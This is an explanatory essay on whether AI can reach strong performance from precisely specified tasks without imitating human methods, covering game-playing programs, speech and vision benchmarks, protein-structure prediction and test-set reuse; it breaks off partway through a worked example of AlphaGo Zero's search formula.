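# Can precisely specified tasks yield capable AI without imitating human methods?

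## What is a precisely specified task, and what counts as imitating humans?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to make computers do things that take intelligence when people do them, such as recognising speech, playing chess or proving theorems. A programmer can get a method for such a task from people, either by asking experts how they do it and writing down their rules, or by collecting records of what people did and training a program to do the same. The method can also come from the task itself. If the programmer can state exactly what counts as success, a computer can try many methods and keep those that succeed, whether or not any person has used them.

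Starting from the task requires a *task specification*, which states what a system receives, what it may do, and how its result is scored. In noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), the system receives the state of nine squares, may mark any empty one, and gets a win, a draw or a loss at the end. The procedure that assigns the score is the *evaluator*, which here is the rules of the game. A specification is precise if a computer can run the evaluator without asking for anyone's opinion. "Get three in a row" is precise in this sense, but "write a moving poem" is not, because someone has to judge whether the poem is moving.

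A system's *policy* is the rule by which it picks its next action, and its *objective* is the number that training or search is meant to raise or lower. The objective is often the evaluator's score, but a program that copies people has a different objective from one that tries to win, even when both play the same game.

### How human practice gets into a program

Experts can write rules for a program to follow. McCarthy (2007), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, an introduction for laymen, describes the usual procedure, in which a "knowledge engineer" interviews specialists and tries to turn what they know into a program. MYCIN, an early example from 1974, diagnosed bacterial infections of the blood and suggested treatments. It did better than medical students and practising doctors as long as its users respected its limits. Those limits were severe because the program covered bacteria,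 symptoms and treatments, but not patients, hospitals or death.

People's behaviour can also serve as training data. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, first learn to predict the next word in enormous collections of human-written text, without anyone programming in the rules of grammar.

People can also supply the measure of success. A chatbot's developers may pay raters to pick the better of two answers, then train the program to give the kind of answer that raters pick. A speech recogniser's score depends on how many words differ from a human transcriber's version. Once the transcripts exist, a computer can count the differences unaided, so the task is precise, but the standard still comes from people.

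A program can lack one kind of human input and still depend heavily on another. A modern speech recogniser contains no expert's rules about vowels, but it is trained and scored on human transcripts. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program of the early 1990s, learned by playing against itself rather than from human games, but its designer, Gerald Tesauro, had devised by hand some of the board features it took as input. So the claim that a system "learned without humans" means little unless we know which kind of human input it lacked. Choosing the task does not count as imitation. People invented noughts and crosses, for example, but its rules don't specify how to play it well.

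### Noughts and crosses, several ways

On a tic-tac-toe board with squares numbered 1 to 9, row by row from the top left, X holds the opposite corners 1 and 9, O holds the centre, and O is to move. O can keep the draw by taking any of the four edge squares but loses by taking a corner, even though a corner looks natural. If O takes 3, X has to block the diagonal at 7. X then threatens to complete both the left column and the bottom row, a double threat called a fork, and O can block only one.

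An expert would handle this with a rule. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of AI, used an ordered list of rules in a 1972 program, roughly as follows: complete a line if you can; block the opponent's line; make a fork; prevent the opponent's fork; then prefer the centre, the corner opposite the opponent's, any corner, any side. A program that takes the first rule that applies never loses. It needs no data and almost no computing, and anyone can see why it made a move. But its author must already know how to play perfectly. Without the rule about preventing forks, the program gets down to "any corner" in the two-corner position and loses. Children seem to learn in a similar way. *Flexible Strategy Use in Young Children’s Tic-Tac-Toe* (1993) describes their strategies as sets of rules, to which they add new rules one at a time. The list for noughts and crosses is complete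 after eight entries, but nobody has completed one for chess or Go.

*Imitation learning* trains a system to reproduce recorded human behaviour, so nobody has to write out a strategy by hand. A developer collects games, splits them into pairs (a position, and the move a person made there), and trains a policy to predict the move from the position. The developer keeps some games out of training as a *test set* and counts how often the policy predicts the moves in them. This count measures agreement with people, so if most of the recorded players took a corner in the two-corner position, a policy that takes the corner does well on the test set but loses the game. The policy may play somewhat better than the average player it learned from, because occasional individual mistakes average out, but it still learns the mistakes that most players share. It also has little data to guide it in positions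 that the players never reached.

Or one can give the program only the rules and the score. In a game this small it can look at everything. Juul, in *255168 ways of playing tic tac toe*, describes a program that does so by minimax, a procedure that goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. Give every finished game a value V: +1 if X won, 0 for a draw, −1 if O won. Then work backwards through the unfinished positions:

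- if X is to move, V is the highest value among the positions X can reach in one move;
- if O is to move, V is the lowest value among the positions O can reach in one move.

In the two-corner position, the corner replies score +1 and the edge replies score 0, so a program playing O takes an edge, even though nothing in the program represents a fork. A computer can quickly go through all 255,168 possible games. Looking ahead through moves and replies before choosing is called *tree search*. Bigger games have too many lines of play to search completely, so a chess program has to stop partway and estimate how good the position is.

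A program can also learn from the score without looking ahead. *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (Michie, 1963) describes a learner made of matchboxes. It had one box for each of the 287 essentially different positions that the opening player can face, and each box held beads whose colours stood for moves. To choose a move, the operator shook the box for the current position and took the bead that rolled to the front. After a win, the operator added three beads of the colour drawn to each box used in the game. After a draw the operator added one, and after a loss the operator removed the drawn bead.

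The opening box began with four beads for each of three moves (centre, corner, edge), so each move had one chance in three. A win after a centre opening raised the centre to 7 beads in 15, or 47 per cent, and a loss lowered it to 3 in 11, or 27 per cent. Boxes for late positions began with a single bead per move, so results changed them faster, on the reasoning that late moves are probably more responsible for the outcome. Adjusting the beads, which are the system's policy, in this way is *reinforcement learning*, or training by trial and error that increases the likelihood of actions leading to higher *reward*, the score the system receives.

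A computer version played about one game a second. Against an opponent that moved at random, it did not settle into faultless play. Michie thought this was almost certainly because the rewards were too strong and early results counted for too much. When both sides learned, they came close to expert play after a few hundred games. This was an early form of *self-play*, in which a system learns from games against copies of itself. AlphaGo Zero later used self-play to master Go.

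Michie didn't build any knowledge of good play into the matchboxes. He still used some human judgement when he chose to count rotations and mirror images as one position and to reward a win three times as much as a draw. The bigger limit is that the machine needed a box for every position. Larger games require a system that can apply what it learned in one position to similar ones, and modern systems use neural networks to do this.

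### Likeness or results

Before the term "artificial intelligence" existed, Turing (1950) proposed in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* to replace the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. The machine does well if the interrogator is often wrong. The task is clear enough about what the machine receives and what it may do, but the evaluator is a person who judges how humanlike the machine seems. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the respondent is asked to add 34,957 and 70,764, pauses for about half a minute, and answers 105,621. The correct sum is 105,721. Whether or not Turing intended the error, a slow, wrong answer can help the machine in this game by making it seem human.

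Turing considered the objection that a machine might fail his imitation game even though it does something that deserves to be called thinking, because what it does is very different from what people do. A man pretending to be a machine would likewise fail at once, through slow and inaccurate arithmetic. Turing called this objection very strong and replied only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does manage to play the game well. McCarthy also calls the test one-sided, since a machine that passes is intelligent, but a machine could be intelligent and know too little about people to pass.

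The standard that came to prevail in AI treats intelligence as rational action. It judges a system by how well its actions achieve the objective its designers set, regardless of whether it resembles a human. Economists and control engineers use much the same standard, under the names of utility and cost. This approach is often compared to flight, because inventors got aircraft to work once they stopped imitating birds and turned to wind tunnels and aerodynamics. The comparison seems fair, but it leaves out how easily the inventors could judge success, since a machine either stays in the air or doesn't. For a lot of mental work, the hard part is specifying what would count as success.

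McCarthy agreed that AI need not confine itself to methods that biologists can observe, and that researchers may use far more computation than any person could. But he disliked how chess programs had come to examine millions of positions, which he saw as substituting computation for understanding. He compared the contests between these programs to geneticists breeding fruit flies for racing. He thought that when a computer needs a huge amount of computation to match a person, its designers have failed to understand the mechanisms that do the task efficiently.

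### "The Bitter Lesson"

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same history. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) starts from the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. Researchers mostly work as if their computation were fixed, and within a single project it nearly is. If computation per dollar doubles every two years, it grows less than threefold during a three-year project but about a thousandfold over twenty years. With computation fixed, adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to get a better result, so researchers add it, it helps, and they find it satisfying.

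General methods, by which Sutton means search and learning, can use the extra computation when it becomes available. Hand-built knowledge can't, and it tends to complicate a program in ways that make the general methods harder to apply. Knowledge and computation need not conflict in principle, but working on one takes time from the other, and people become attached to the approach they have worked on. Progress from hand-built knowledge therefore levels off, and the breakthrough comes from search and learning. Sutton's cases are chess, where deep search beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997; Go, where search combined with self-play had similar success some twenty years later; speech recognition; and computer vision. Sutton also concludes that the contents of minds are too complex to write down, so builders should stop putting in their own ideas about space, objects or symmetries,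 and put in only methods that can discover such things.

This is an argument from history, and other researchers dispute how well the history fits. Even the cases that favour it relied partly on human knowledge. McCarthy noted that beating a world champion by brute force took "known reliable heuristics" as well as the capacity to examine 200 million positions a second, and Sutton grants that modern vision systems keep a few built-in notions, such as convolution (applying the same small filter everywhere in an image). More important for the question of imitation, all four cases had a clear score from the start, which Sutton takes for granted.

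Sutton's 2019 argument is against knowledge that researchers build in by hand, not against all human input. The speech recognisers he counts as successes learned from huge training sets that people had produced. His argument also doesn't rule out a language model that learns from billions of pages of human writing, since such a model contains very little hand-built knowledge, even though it contains an enormous amount of recorded human behaviour.

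### Learning from experience

Six years later, Sutton extended his criticism to the records and the judgements. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, an essay of April 2025, he and David Silver, who had led the work on the Go program AlphaGo at DeepMind, accept that imitation can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level but doubt that it can go much further. They argue that in mathematics, coding and science, developers have used up most of the data good enough to improve a strong system, or soon will, and that human records don't contain theorems nobody has found yet. To keep improving, a system needs data that improves with it, and the one source they see is the system's own interaction with an environment. They expect such data eventually to dwarf human data. Their main example is AlphaProof, a theorem-proving program that started from about a hundred thousand human-written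 formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by working against a proof checker.

Silver and Sutton object to human judgement when it comes before the consequences. If an expert scores a proposed cake recipe by reading it, the system can never learn that a recipe the expert underrates is delicious. A score from someone who eats the cake and reports how it tasted is "grounded", since it measures an effect in the world. Silver and Sutton therefore still want people to give feedback, as long as they report results rather than predict them.

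Silver and Sutton's essay is a forecast with no experiments of its own, and it gives no figures for its claim that progress from human data is "demonstrably slowing". They explain that the field turned to human data because earlier reinforcement learning systems mastered closed problems with one exact reward but did not make the jump to open-ended problems, where the reward is hard to define. For those problems, they propose a reward that a neural network computes from measurable signals. If a user wants to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and step counts, and adjust the combination over time according to the user's satisfaction. Human judgement would still guide the reward, though much less of it would be needed, and they concede that this does not guarantee a perfect match with what people want. They also expect systems that move away from human ways of thinking to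 be harder to interpret.

Silver has since gone further than the essay. His London company, Ineffable Intelligence, wants to build what he calls a superlearner, which would learn everything from its own experience, with no pre-training (Huang and Lin, *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by one of its investors). AlphaProof, the essay's best example, still started from a hundred thousand human proofs.

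## How did shared tests drive progress in speech, vision and protein structure?

Speech recognition and computer vision are two of Sutton's four cases in which search and learning outperformed hand-built knowledge. Unlike chess and Go, they had no built-in score, so people had to decide what a system would hear or see, which answers counted as right, and how to add up the mistakes. Such decisions produce a *benchmark*, a shared task with fixed data and a fixed scoring method, on which anyone can compare systems from different groups. In speech research, funders pushed for benchmarks after some twenty years of disappointment.

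### Pierce's complaint and DARPA's answer

In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) reported to the US National Academy of Sciences on machine translation. According to Cieri, Liberman and colleagues (2022), in *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing*, the committee found that readers took longer to read machine-translated text and understood less of it, even after a human editor had corrected it. The editing also made it cost more than an ordinary human translation. American research on machine translation then nearly stopped for more than a decade.

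The committee's chairman was John Pierce, a Bell Labs executive who had supervised the team that built the first transistor. Three years later he criticized speech recognition in a letter to an acoustics journal, quoted at length in Liberman's *Why Human Language Technology (almost) works* (2015). Pierce thought that a machine able to type whatever it heard would need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of English. He was harsher about the researchers, whose work he wrote had been "an experience, not an experiment." In his account, they would build an elaborate system, it would do very little or fail for obscure reasons, and nobody would learn anything from the failure.

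The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research funder, tried again in the early 1970s with a project that applied the AI of the day to understanding speech. The project was considered a failure, and DARPA funded almost no such work for about ten years. When the agency returned to speech in the mid-1980s, it changed how it judged results. Liberman credits the new design to Charles Wayne, a programme manager on loan from the National Security Agency. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history of AI research based partly on 45 interviews, credits another manager, Allen Sears, with the idea and Wayne with running the first contest in 1987.

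The design addressed each of Pierce's criticisms. DARPA defined the task in detail, with advice from the researchers, and published the training data at the start but withheld the final test data. A neutral body, the National Bureau of Standards (now the National Institute of Standards and Technology), ran the tests and eventually supplied the scoring software too. When the results came in, participants had to explain their methods to one another so that everyone could copy what worked. Projects had previously been judged very differently. According to a DARPA-commissioned history cited by Koch and Peterson, managers without the technical background to assess the work judged it partly by how nervous the speaker looked.

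### Counting wrong words

The early tests used a vocabulary of about a thousand words, taken from the Navy's management of its ships. People read out questions and commands, and the system had to write down the words. Its score was the *word error rate*. To compute it, a program lines up the system's output with the correct transcript in whichever way gives the fewest errors, then counts the substituted words (S), the deleted words (D) and the inserted words (I), and divides by the number of words in the transcript (N):

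word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

If the speaker says "how many ships left the port on Monday" and the system writes "how many chips left port on a Monday", it has substituted "chips" for "ships", dropped "the" and inserted "a". That makes three errors in eight words, or 37.5 per cent. The measure is crude, since dropping "the" counts as much as mistaking "ships" for "chips", and a system that inserts enough extra words can score above 100 per cent. But a computer can calculate it in a moment, and nobody can improve a score by arguing.

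Even this simple count required agreed spellings. In *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures*, the official notes for the 1988 tests, Pallett reports that one group's system wrote "San Diego" as two words where the reference list had one. This distorted the scoring until the Bureau imposed a standard spelling for everything. Pallett takes 2.5 per cent substitutions, 2.5 per cent insertions and 1.5 per cent deletions as typical of the best results of October 1987, for a word error rate of 6.5 per cent. Those systems used a grammar that restricted which words could follow which. Without one, the worst results had only about a fifth of the words right.

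### How statistics overtook rules

The 1987 contest had two entrants. Carnegie Mellon University brought a system built on hand-written rules. BBN, a research company in Massachusetts, brought a *hidden Markov model*, which treats speech as the output of a chain of hidden states, roughly the successive parts of each speech sound. Each state has a probability of producing any given bit of sound and a probability of passing to the next state. Training sets these probabilities from recordings and their transcripts. To recognise a sentence, the program looks for the words W that make the following product as large as possible, given the recorded sound A:

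P(A | W) × P(W)

The first factor is the probability of hearing that sound if someone said those words. The second is the probability that anyone would say them. If the sound fits "chips" slightly better than "ships", say 0.5 against 0.4, but "ships" is two hundred times more likely after "how many" in Navy talk, the program writes "ships". It estimates the second probability by counting how often the words occur together, so it needs no rule about ships.

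According to Koch and Peterson, the statistical system surprised everyone by narrowly winning in 1987, then won decisively the next year against a larger field. The 1987 result deserves less weight than it usually gets. According to Pallett's notes, BBN's system transcribed 25 sentences from each of four people whose voices it had trained on, while Carnegie Mellon's had the harder task of transcribing ten sentences from each of ten people it had not trained on. Each group also used its own scoring software. The Bureau did not choose a single set of 300 sentences for both kinds of system until June 1988. By then Carnegie Mellon had a new recogniser, Sphinx, also built on hidden Markov models.

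BBN's own experiments show more directly where statistics beat rules. Schwartz, Barry and colleagues (1989), in *Combining Multiple Knowledge Sources for Continuous Speech Recognition*, had expected that listing several pronunciations for each word would help, since people pronounce words in different ways. But the system did best with one pronunciation per word. Every extra variant made a word easier to confuse with others, and the statistical models of each sound, which took account of neighbouring sounds, already captured most of the variation. Sphinx improved dramatically when its builders took BBN's advice and removed their alternative pronunciations.

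For grammar, too, a statistical method outperformed a hand-written one. One standard test grammar allowed only word pairs that occurred in sentence patterns written for the task. A statistical grammar allowed every sequence but gave some a much higher probability than others. On new sentences, the word error rate was 22 per cent with the word-pair grammar and 10 per cent with the statistical grammar, partly because people had used word pairs that the first grammar did not allow.

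The winning systems still contained a good deal of linguistics. BBN's used a hand-compiled phonetic dictionary, and its statistical grammar grouped words into hand-made classes, so a training sentence about one ship also served as data about all the others. This was a sensible way to stretch the small amount of training data. Where counting worked better, BBN used it instead of experts' judgement about which pronunciations and sentences were possible.

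Liberman thinks the form of the contest encouraged statistical methods, because every program had to guess at the same ambiguous evidence, which made recognition a kind of gambling. Automatic scoring also let researchers test small changes by themselves. Some who had complained about official tests twice a year were soon testing their own systems every hour. Most gains were small, but they added up, and groups with no DARPA money joined in for the data and the contact with other researchers. Liberman counted the papers at two conferences to show how far the practice of using shared data and formal measures spread. None of the 34 presentations at a 1983 meeting on language processing used a published data set or a formal measure, while all 274 at a comparable meeting in 2010 used published data and published evaluation methods.

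Progress was still slow. Lippmann (1997), in *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, found that machines often made more than ten times as many errors as people on clearly recorded, read speech, the easiest kind. On Switchboard, a collection of ordinary telephone conversations, the word error rate stayed between 20 and 30 per cent around 2000. It fell to just under 6 per cent only with neural networks, in 2016, when Microsoft researchers measured their system as about level with professional transcribers.

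### ImageNet

The ImageNet benchmark, a collection of labelled photographs that first appeared in 2009, did the same for computer vision. Its makers took nouns from WordNet, a database of English words, and searched the web for pictures of each. They paid people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small jobs, to check whether each picture matched its noun. About 49,000 workers in 167 countries did the labelling, according to *Datasets*, a chapter in a textbook on fairness and machine learning.

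An annual contest ran from 2010 to 2017 on part of this collection, with about 1.3 million pictures in 1,000 classes. Researchers wanted many classes that were hard to tell apart, so they included 118 breeds of dog. Only three classes were kinds of people: groom, baseball player and scuba diver. The main score was the *top-5 error*, the share of test pictures for which the official label was not among the five classes a system named. Allowing five answers made up for pictures that contain several things but carry one label.

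The winner's top-5 error was 28.2 per cent in 2010 and 25.8 per cent in 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won with a neural network, now known as AlexNet, that had an error of 15.3 per cent, while the runner-up's was 26.2 per cent. By 2015 the winning error was below 4 per cent, compared with 5.1 per cent for a researcher who had trained himself to recognise the classes and then labelled 1,500 of the test pictures by hand.

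Most of AlexNet's rivals worked in stages, and people had designed the early ones. A typical system began with SIFT, a descriptor that summarizes in 128 numbers how sharply and in which direction the brightness changes within a small patch of the picture. The system then combined the numbers from thousands of patches into a description of the whole picture. Only the last stage, a statistical classifier, learned which descriptions went with which labels.

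AlexNet learned the early stages too. A neural network consists of layers of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights and adds up the results. AlexNet had eight such layers and about 60 million weights. It took in pixels and produced a probability for each of the 1,000 classes. If it gave the right label a probability of 0.1, its penalty was −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. At a probability of 0.9, the penalty was about 0.1. Training nudged every weight in the direction that would reduce the penalty, and repeated this over millions of pictures.

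The first layer had 96 small filters, each covering a patch of 11 by 11 pixels. They started as random noise. After training, many had become stripes at particular angles, which detect edges, and others had become blobs of colour. Training had therefore produced something like the edge measurements that people used to design by hand. It had also produced all the later stages of processing, including combinations of patterns that nobody had thought to describe.

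People were still involved in two ways. They supplied the labels, so a network that scores well has learned to match the workers' answers, and it loses points for a correct answer where the workers were wrong. But the labels don't record how the workers recognised a spaniel, so the network couldn't have copied their method, and it relies on rather different cues. The designers also built in some of their own knowledge. They used convolution, one of the built-in notions that Sutton grants, and they added cropped and mirrored copies of the training pictures because they knew that mirroring a picture of a dog doesn't change what it shows.

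Koch and Peterson stress that little of this was new. AlexNet's design was close to that of LeNet, a network from 1989 with about 10,000 weights. The difference was that researchers now had more labelled pictures and had discovered that graphics cards made for video games could train much bigger networks. Sutton describes this pattern, though he says less about the 49,000 people who labelled the pictures.

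### Protein structure

One important benchmark, for predicting protein structure, took its correct answers from laboratory measurements. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can easily read the sequence of the chain, but finding the shape requires X-ray crystallography or similar methods, which can take months or years for a single protein. The computer must predict from the sequence where the atoms end up.

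Since 1994, the Critical Assessment of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP) has run a contest every two years to test predictions of protein shapes. The organisers collect proteins whose shapes experimenters have just worked out, or are about to, but have not published. Teams receive only the sequences, and independent assessors compare their predictions with the measured shapes. The test is blind in a way that ImageNet never was, because each round uses new proteins whose shapes are not public when teams submit their predictions.

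The usual score is the *global distance test*, which runs from 0 to 100. The assessors lay the predicted shape over the measured one as closely as possible, then find what percentage of the amino acids lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The score is the average of the four percentages. If 40 per cent are within 1 ångström, 60 within 2, 80 within 4 and 100 within 8, the score is 70. The organisers consider a score of about 90 comparable with experiment.

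For years the best teams scored a median of around 40 on the hardest proteins, those with no known relative to use as a template. DeepMind's AlphaFold raised this to just under 60 in 2018. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 reached 87 on the hardest proteins and a median of 92.4 across all the proteins in the test. John Jumper and colleagues, who built it, reported in 2021 that its typical error along the protein's backbone was about 1 ångström, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. Andrei Lupas's laboratory in Tübingen had been trying for about a decade to solve the structure of one of the 2020 proteins from X-ray data. With AlphaFold 2's prediction as a guide, the laboratory solved it in half an hour. Jumper and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

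AlphaFold 2 had no human method to imitate, because nobody can tell how a protein folds by looking at its sequence. But it trained on a public archive of roughly 170,000 structures that experimenters had determined over half a century. Its designers also drew on biology. They gave it the sequences of related proteins from other organisms as well as the target's own, since two positions that tend to mutate together are often in contact, and they built the network around the geometry of chains in space. That is more built-in knowledge than Sutton's advice would allow, but it doesn't seem to have hurt the results.

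Shared data and a fixed score don't guarantee such progress. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) discusses the Fragile Families Challenge, in which about 160 teams tried to predict how the lives of young people in a long-running American study would turn out. The set-up was much the same as in speech or vision, but every team did badly. We can't tell from the scores alone whether such outcomes are inherently hard to predict, the study included too few families, or the data lacked the things that matter.

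### Why reusing the same test did not ruin it

The rule in statistics is to use a test set once. Researchers constantly break this rule with benchmarks, and the danger was clear from the start. In *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests*, Pallett warned that anyone who tests many variants of a system on the same material is in effect training on it. Twenty-five years later, thousands of researchers were testing many variants of their systems on the same ImageNet data.

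A test score estimates how often a system is right. If a system is right on a fraction p of all the examples it might meet, its score on n randomly drawn examples will typically miss p by about √(p(1 − p)/n), which is never more than 1/(2√n). This typical error is at most 5 percentage points with 100 examples and half a point with 10,000. Reducing it to the size of some difference ε takes on the order of 1/ε² examples, so telling apart two systems that differ by one percentage point takes about 10,000 examples, and a difference of a tenth of a point takes about a million. Testing both systems on the same examples helps, since both usually fail on many of the same ones. The first DARPA test had 100 sentences of about eight words each, which leaves an uncertainty of nearly a percentage point around a word error rate of 6.5 per cent.

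The number of test examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of systems tested, provided the systems are all fixed in advance. Under a standard bound, being 95 per cent sure that one system's score is within a percentage point of the truth requires about 18,000 examples. Being equally sure about a million systems at once requires about 88,000, less than five times as many.

Test scores can become misleading when people use them to design the next system. A cheat who knows nothing about the subject could submit 1,000 sets of random answers to a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions. About half would score slightly above 50 per cent by luck. The cheat keeps those, flips every answer in the others, and takes the majority vote of all 1,000 sets on each question. The combined answers will score about 60 per cent on this test, but still 50 per cent on any other. With 10,000 submissions,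 the score on this test rises to about 79 per cent. In theory, then, a decade of competition on one test set could have raised scores without improving the systems.

In a 2019 paper, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Benjamin Recht and colleagues tested whether image classifiers had improved merely by fitting the ImageNet test set. They built a new test set of 10,000 pictures, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and ran many existing systems on it. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the systems kept almost the same order, and each one-point gain on the old test corresponded to a gain of slightly more than one point on the new one. If researchers had merely been fitting the old test, the latest systems should have lost the most, because their designers had had the longest to fit it. The drop more likely occurred because the new pictures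 were a little harder, through small differences in how workers had selected them.

In the *ImageNot* study, Olawale Salaudeen and Moritz Hardt trained the main network designs of the ImageNet years from scratch on a data set of noisy pictures and captions from the web. The data set matched ImageNet in size but was otherwise meant to be as different as possible. The designs ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt concludes more generally that rankings carry over from one data set to another, while absolute scores, such as 92 per cent accuracy, do not, even between similar data sets.

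The reason reuse did so little harm is less certain. Researchers are not trying to cheat in the way just described, and they mostly adopt changes that give a clear improvement, which noise seldom produces. Hardt says the field got away with reuse "mostly by sheer luck".

*Position* (2026), which argues for judging machine-learning research by its ideas, cites contrary evidence. In some studies, the winner depended on which test set the researchers happened to choose. In others, rerunning the training with different random numbers changed a score by more than the reported gain. These findings are probably compatible with those of *ImageNot*, which compared designs that were years apart and differed by several points. Many papers report gains of only a fraction of a point, and the arithmetic above gives no reason to trust rankings based on such small differences. Hardt adds that the earlier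 stability of rankings does not extend to language models, whose training data may have included the test questions.

### Did benchmarks narrow the field?

Koch and Peterson accept that benchmarks worked, but they object to what was lost. Before 2012, several families of methods had similar accuracy but different strengths. Some needed little data, and others reached their answers in ways a person could follow. Papers often included a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples and so shows which methods learn well from few. Later papers mostly replaced the curve with a table of final scores. If a new best score is the surest way to publish, the safest plan is to improve the current best method slightly, and the surest way to improve a neural network is to make it bigger and train it on more data. Koch and Peterson call the outcome a monoculture, after the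 practice of growing a single crop, because one approach produced large gains but left little room for others.

Koch and Peterson's main quantitative evidence is a count of about 90,000 papers from 14 conferences between 1993 and 2018. Work on neural networks rose sharply in 2013, while work on other methods stayed roughly level as the field grew, which they reasonably describe as a loss of relevance. The count can't show that any of the neglected methods would have done better with more attention. They also don't blame benchmarks alone, since the large technology companies had the data and computers to benefit from scaling and little reason to look for anything else.

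Defenders of shared tests usually reply that the gains were real and that few people would have believed in them without the tests. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher interviewed for *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), recalls that neural networks carried a stigma. He thinks the field would probably have taken many more years to adopt them without a striking result on a benchmark that everyone understood. Koch and Peterson concede much of this. They attribute AI's most dramatic progress largely to researchers letting outsiders set the tasks, and they think it is impossible to say whether a monoculture is better or worse for knowledge overall.

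In 2012 neural networks were a neglected approach, and a fixed score helped them win acceptance despite objections from people who preferred other methods. The next neglected approach may find it harder to win acceptance this way. AlexNet trained on two graphics cards in under a week, whereas a new method intended to beat today's best networks on their own benchmarks may need thousands of far more powerful chips before anyone can tell whether it works.

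## How did programs given only the rules overtake programs trained on human games?

The rules of a board game determine who wins, so a program given the rules can play a game to the end, record the winner, and repeat this as often as its computing budget allows. Even so, until 2017 the strongest chess and Go programs all relied on human knowledge of how to play.

### Checkers, backgammon and chess

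In the 1950s Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a program that learned to play checkers (draughts). It searched a few moves ahead and scored the positions it reached by adding up features, such as the number of pieces and control of the centre, each multiplied by a weight. Samuel supplied 38 features, and the program learned which ones to use and how to weight them. It adjusted the weights to bring a position's score closer to the score produced by a search from that position, which was usually more accurate because it looked further ahead. AlphaGo Zero used much the same idea almost sixty years later.

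Tesauro's TD-Gammon replaced the weighted sum with a neural network that estimated the chance of winning. After each move, training adjusted the network's previous estimate towards its new one, and at the end of the game, towards the actual result. The program searched only a move or two ahead. The first version received only the raw board as input. After about 300,000 games against itself, it played roughly as well as the best earlier programs, including one that Tesauro had trained on expert moves. It came close to the best human players only after he added hand-made features.

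Deep Blue, the IBM chess machine that beat Kasparov, learned very little. It relied on *alpha-beta search*, a form of minimax that drops a line of play once that line provably can't affect the choice of move. Experts supplied most of the rest. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes chess programs of this type as combining hand-made features for material, pawn structure and king safety with carefully tuned weights and many special rules about which lines to search more deeply.

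This recipe failed in Go. A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess, and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with about 80. Nobody managed to write a good formula for scoring a Go position. Progress came in 2006 from *Monte Carlo tree search*, which plays out many partly random games from the current position, averages the results, and spends more time on the moves that have done well so far. Plaat (2026) recalls in *Learning to Play* that this upset researchers like himself, who had learned to check every move in case it hid a deep attack. The new method deliberately skipped moves, yet it did much better and brought Go programs to a strong amateur level, where they stayed for years.

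### AlphaGo's use of human games

DeepMind's AlphaGo got past this level with the help of human games. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, first trained a policy network to imitate people, using 30 million positions from an online Go server. It predicted the human player's move in 57.0 per cent of test positions, compared with 44.4 per cent for the best earlier system. A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself, and training made the moves in won games more likely and the moves in lost games less likely. After this training, the copy beat the original in more than 80 per cent of games.

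AlphaGo also needed a value network, which estimates who will win from a given position. Human games were poor training data for it. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone but share the same result, so the network memorised the games. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. The team therefore generated 30 million games of self-play and trained the network on one position from each. It then did nearly as well on new positions as on those it had trained on, with errors of 0.234 and 0.226.

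The search used the policy network to choose which moves to examine, and judged the resulting positions with a mixture of the value network and fast playouts to the end of the game. The policy that imitated people worked better inside the search than the one from self-play, even though the latter was stronger. Silver and colleagues presume that this is because people choose among a variety of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. AlphaGo thus used human habits to choose moves to examine and self-play to judge the resulting positions. It won 494 of 495 games against other programs and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. A later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

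### How AlphaGo Zero learns

AlphaGo Zero followed in 2017 and used no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes its single neural network, which has two outputs. The input is the arrangement of the stones now and at the seven previous moves, and whose turn it is. The first output, p, gives a probability for each of the 361 points on the board and for passing. The second, v, estimates the result for the player to move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The network's weights are random at the start, so the program initially plays randomly.

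To choose a move, the program runs a tree search made up of many *simulations*, each of which follows one line of play from the current position. For every move in the tree it stores three numbers: P, the probability that the network gave the move at first sight; N, the number of simulations that have gone through it; and Q, the average value of the positions those simulations reached. At each step, a simulation follows the move with the highest Q + U, where

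U = k × P × √(total visits to all the moves) / (1 + N)

and k is a constant. Q favours moves that have turned out well. U favours moves that the network liked but the search has hardly tried, and because it is proportional to P/(1 + N), it shrinks as a move collects visits.

Suppose a position has three legal moves, nine simulations have already run, and k is 1. The square root of nine is 3, which gives:

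| Move | P | N | Q | U | Q + U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
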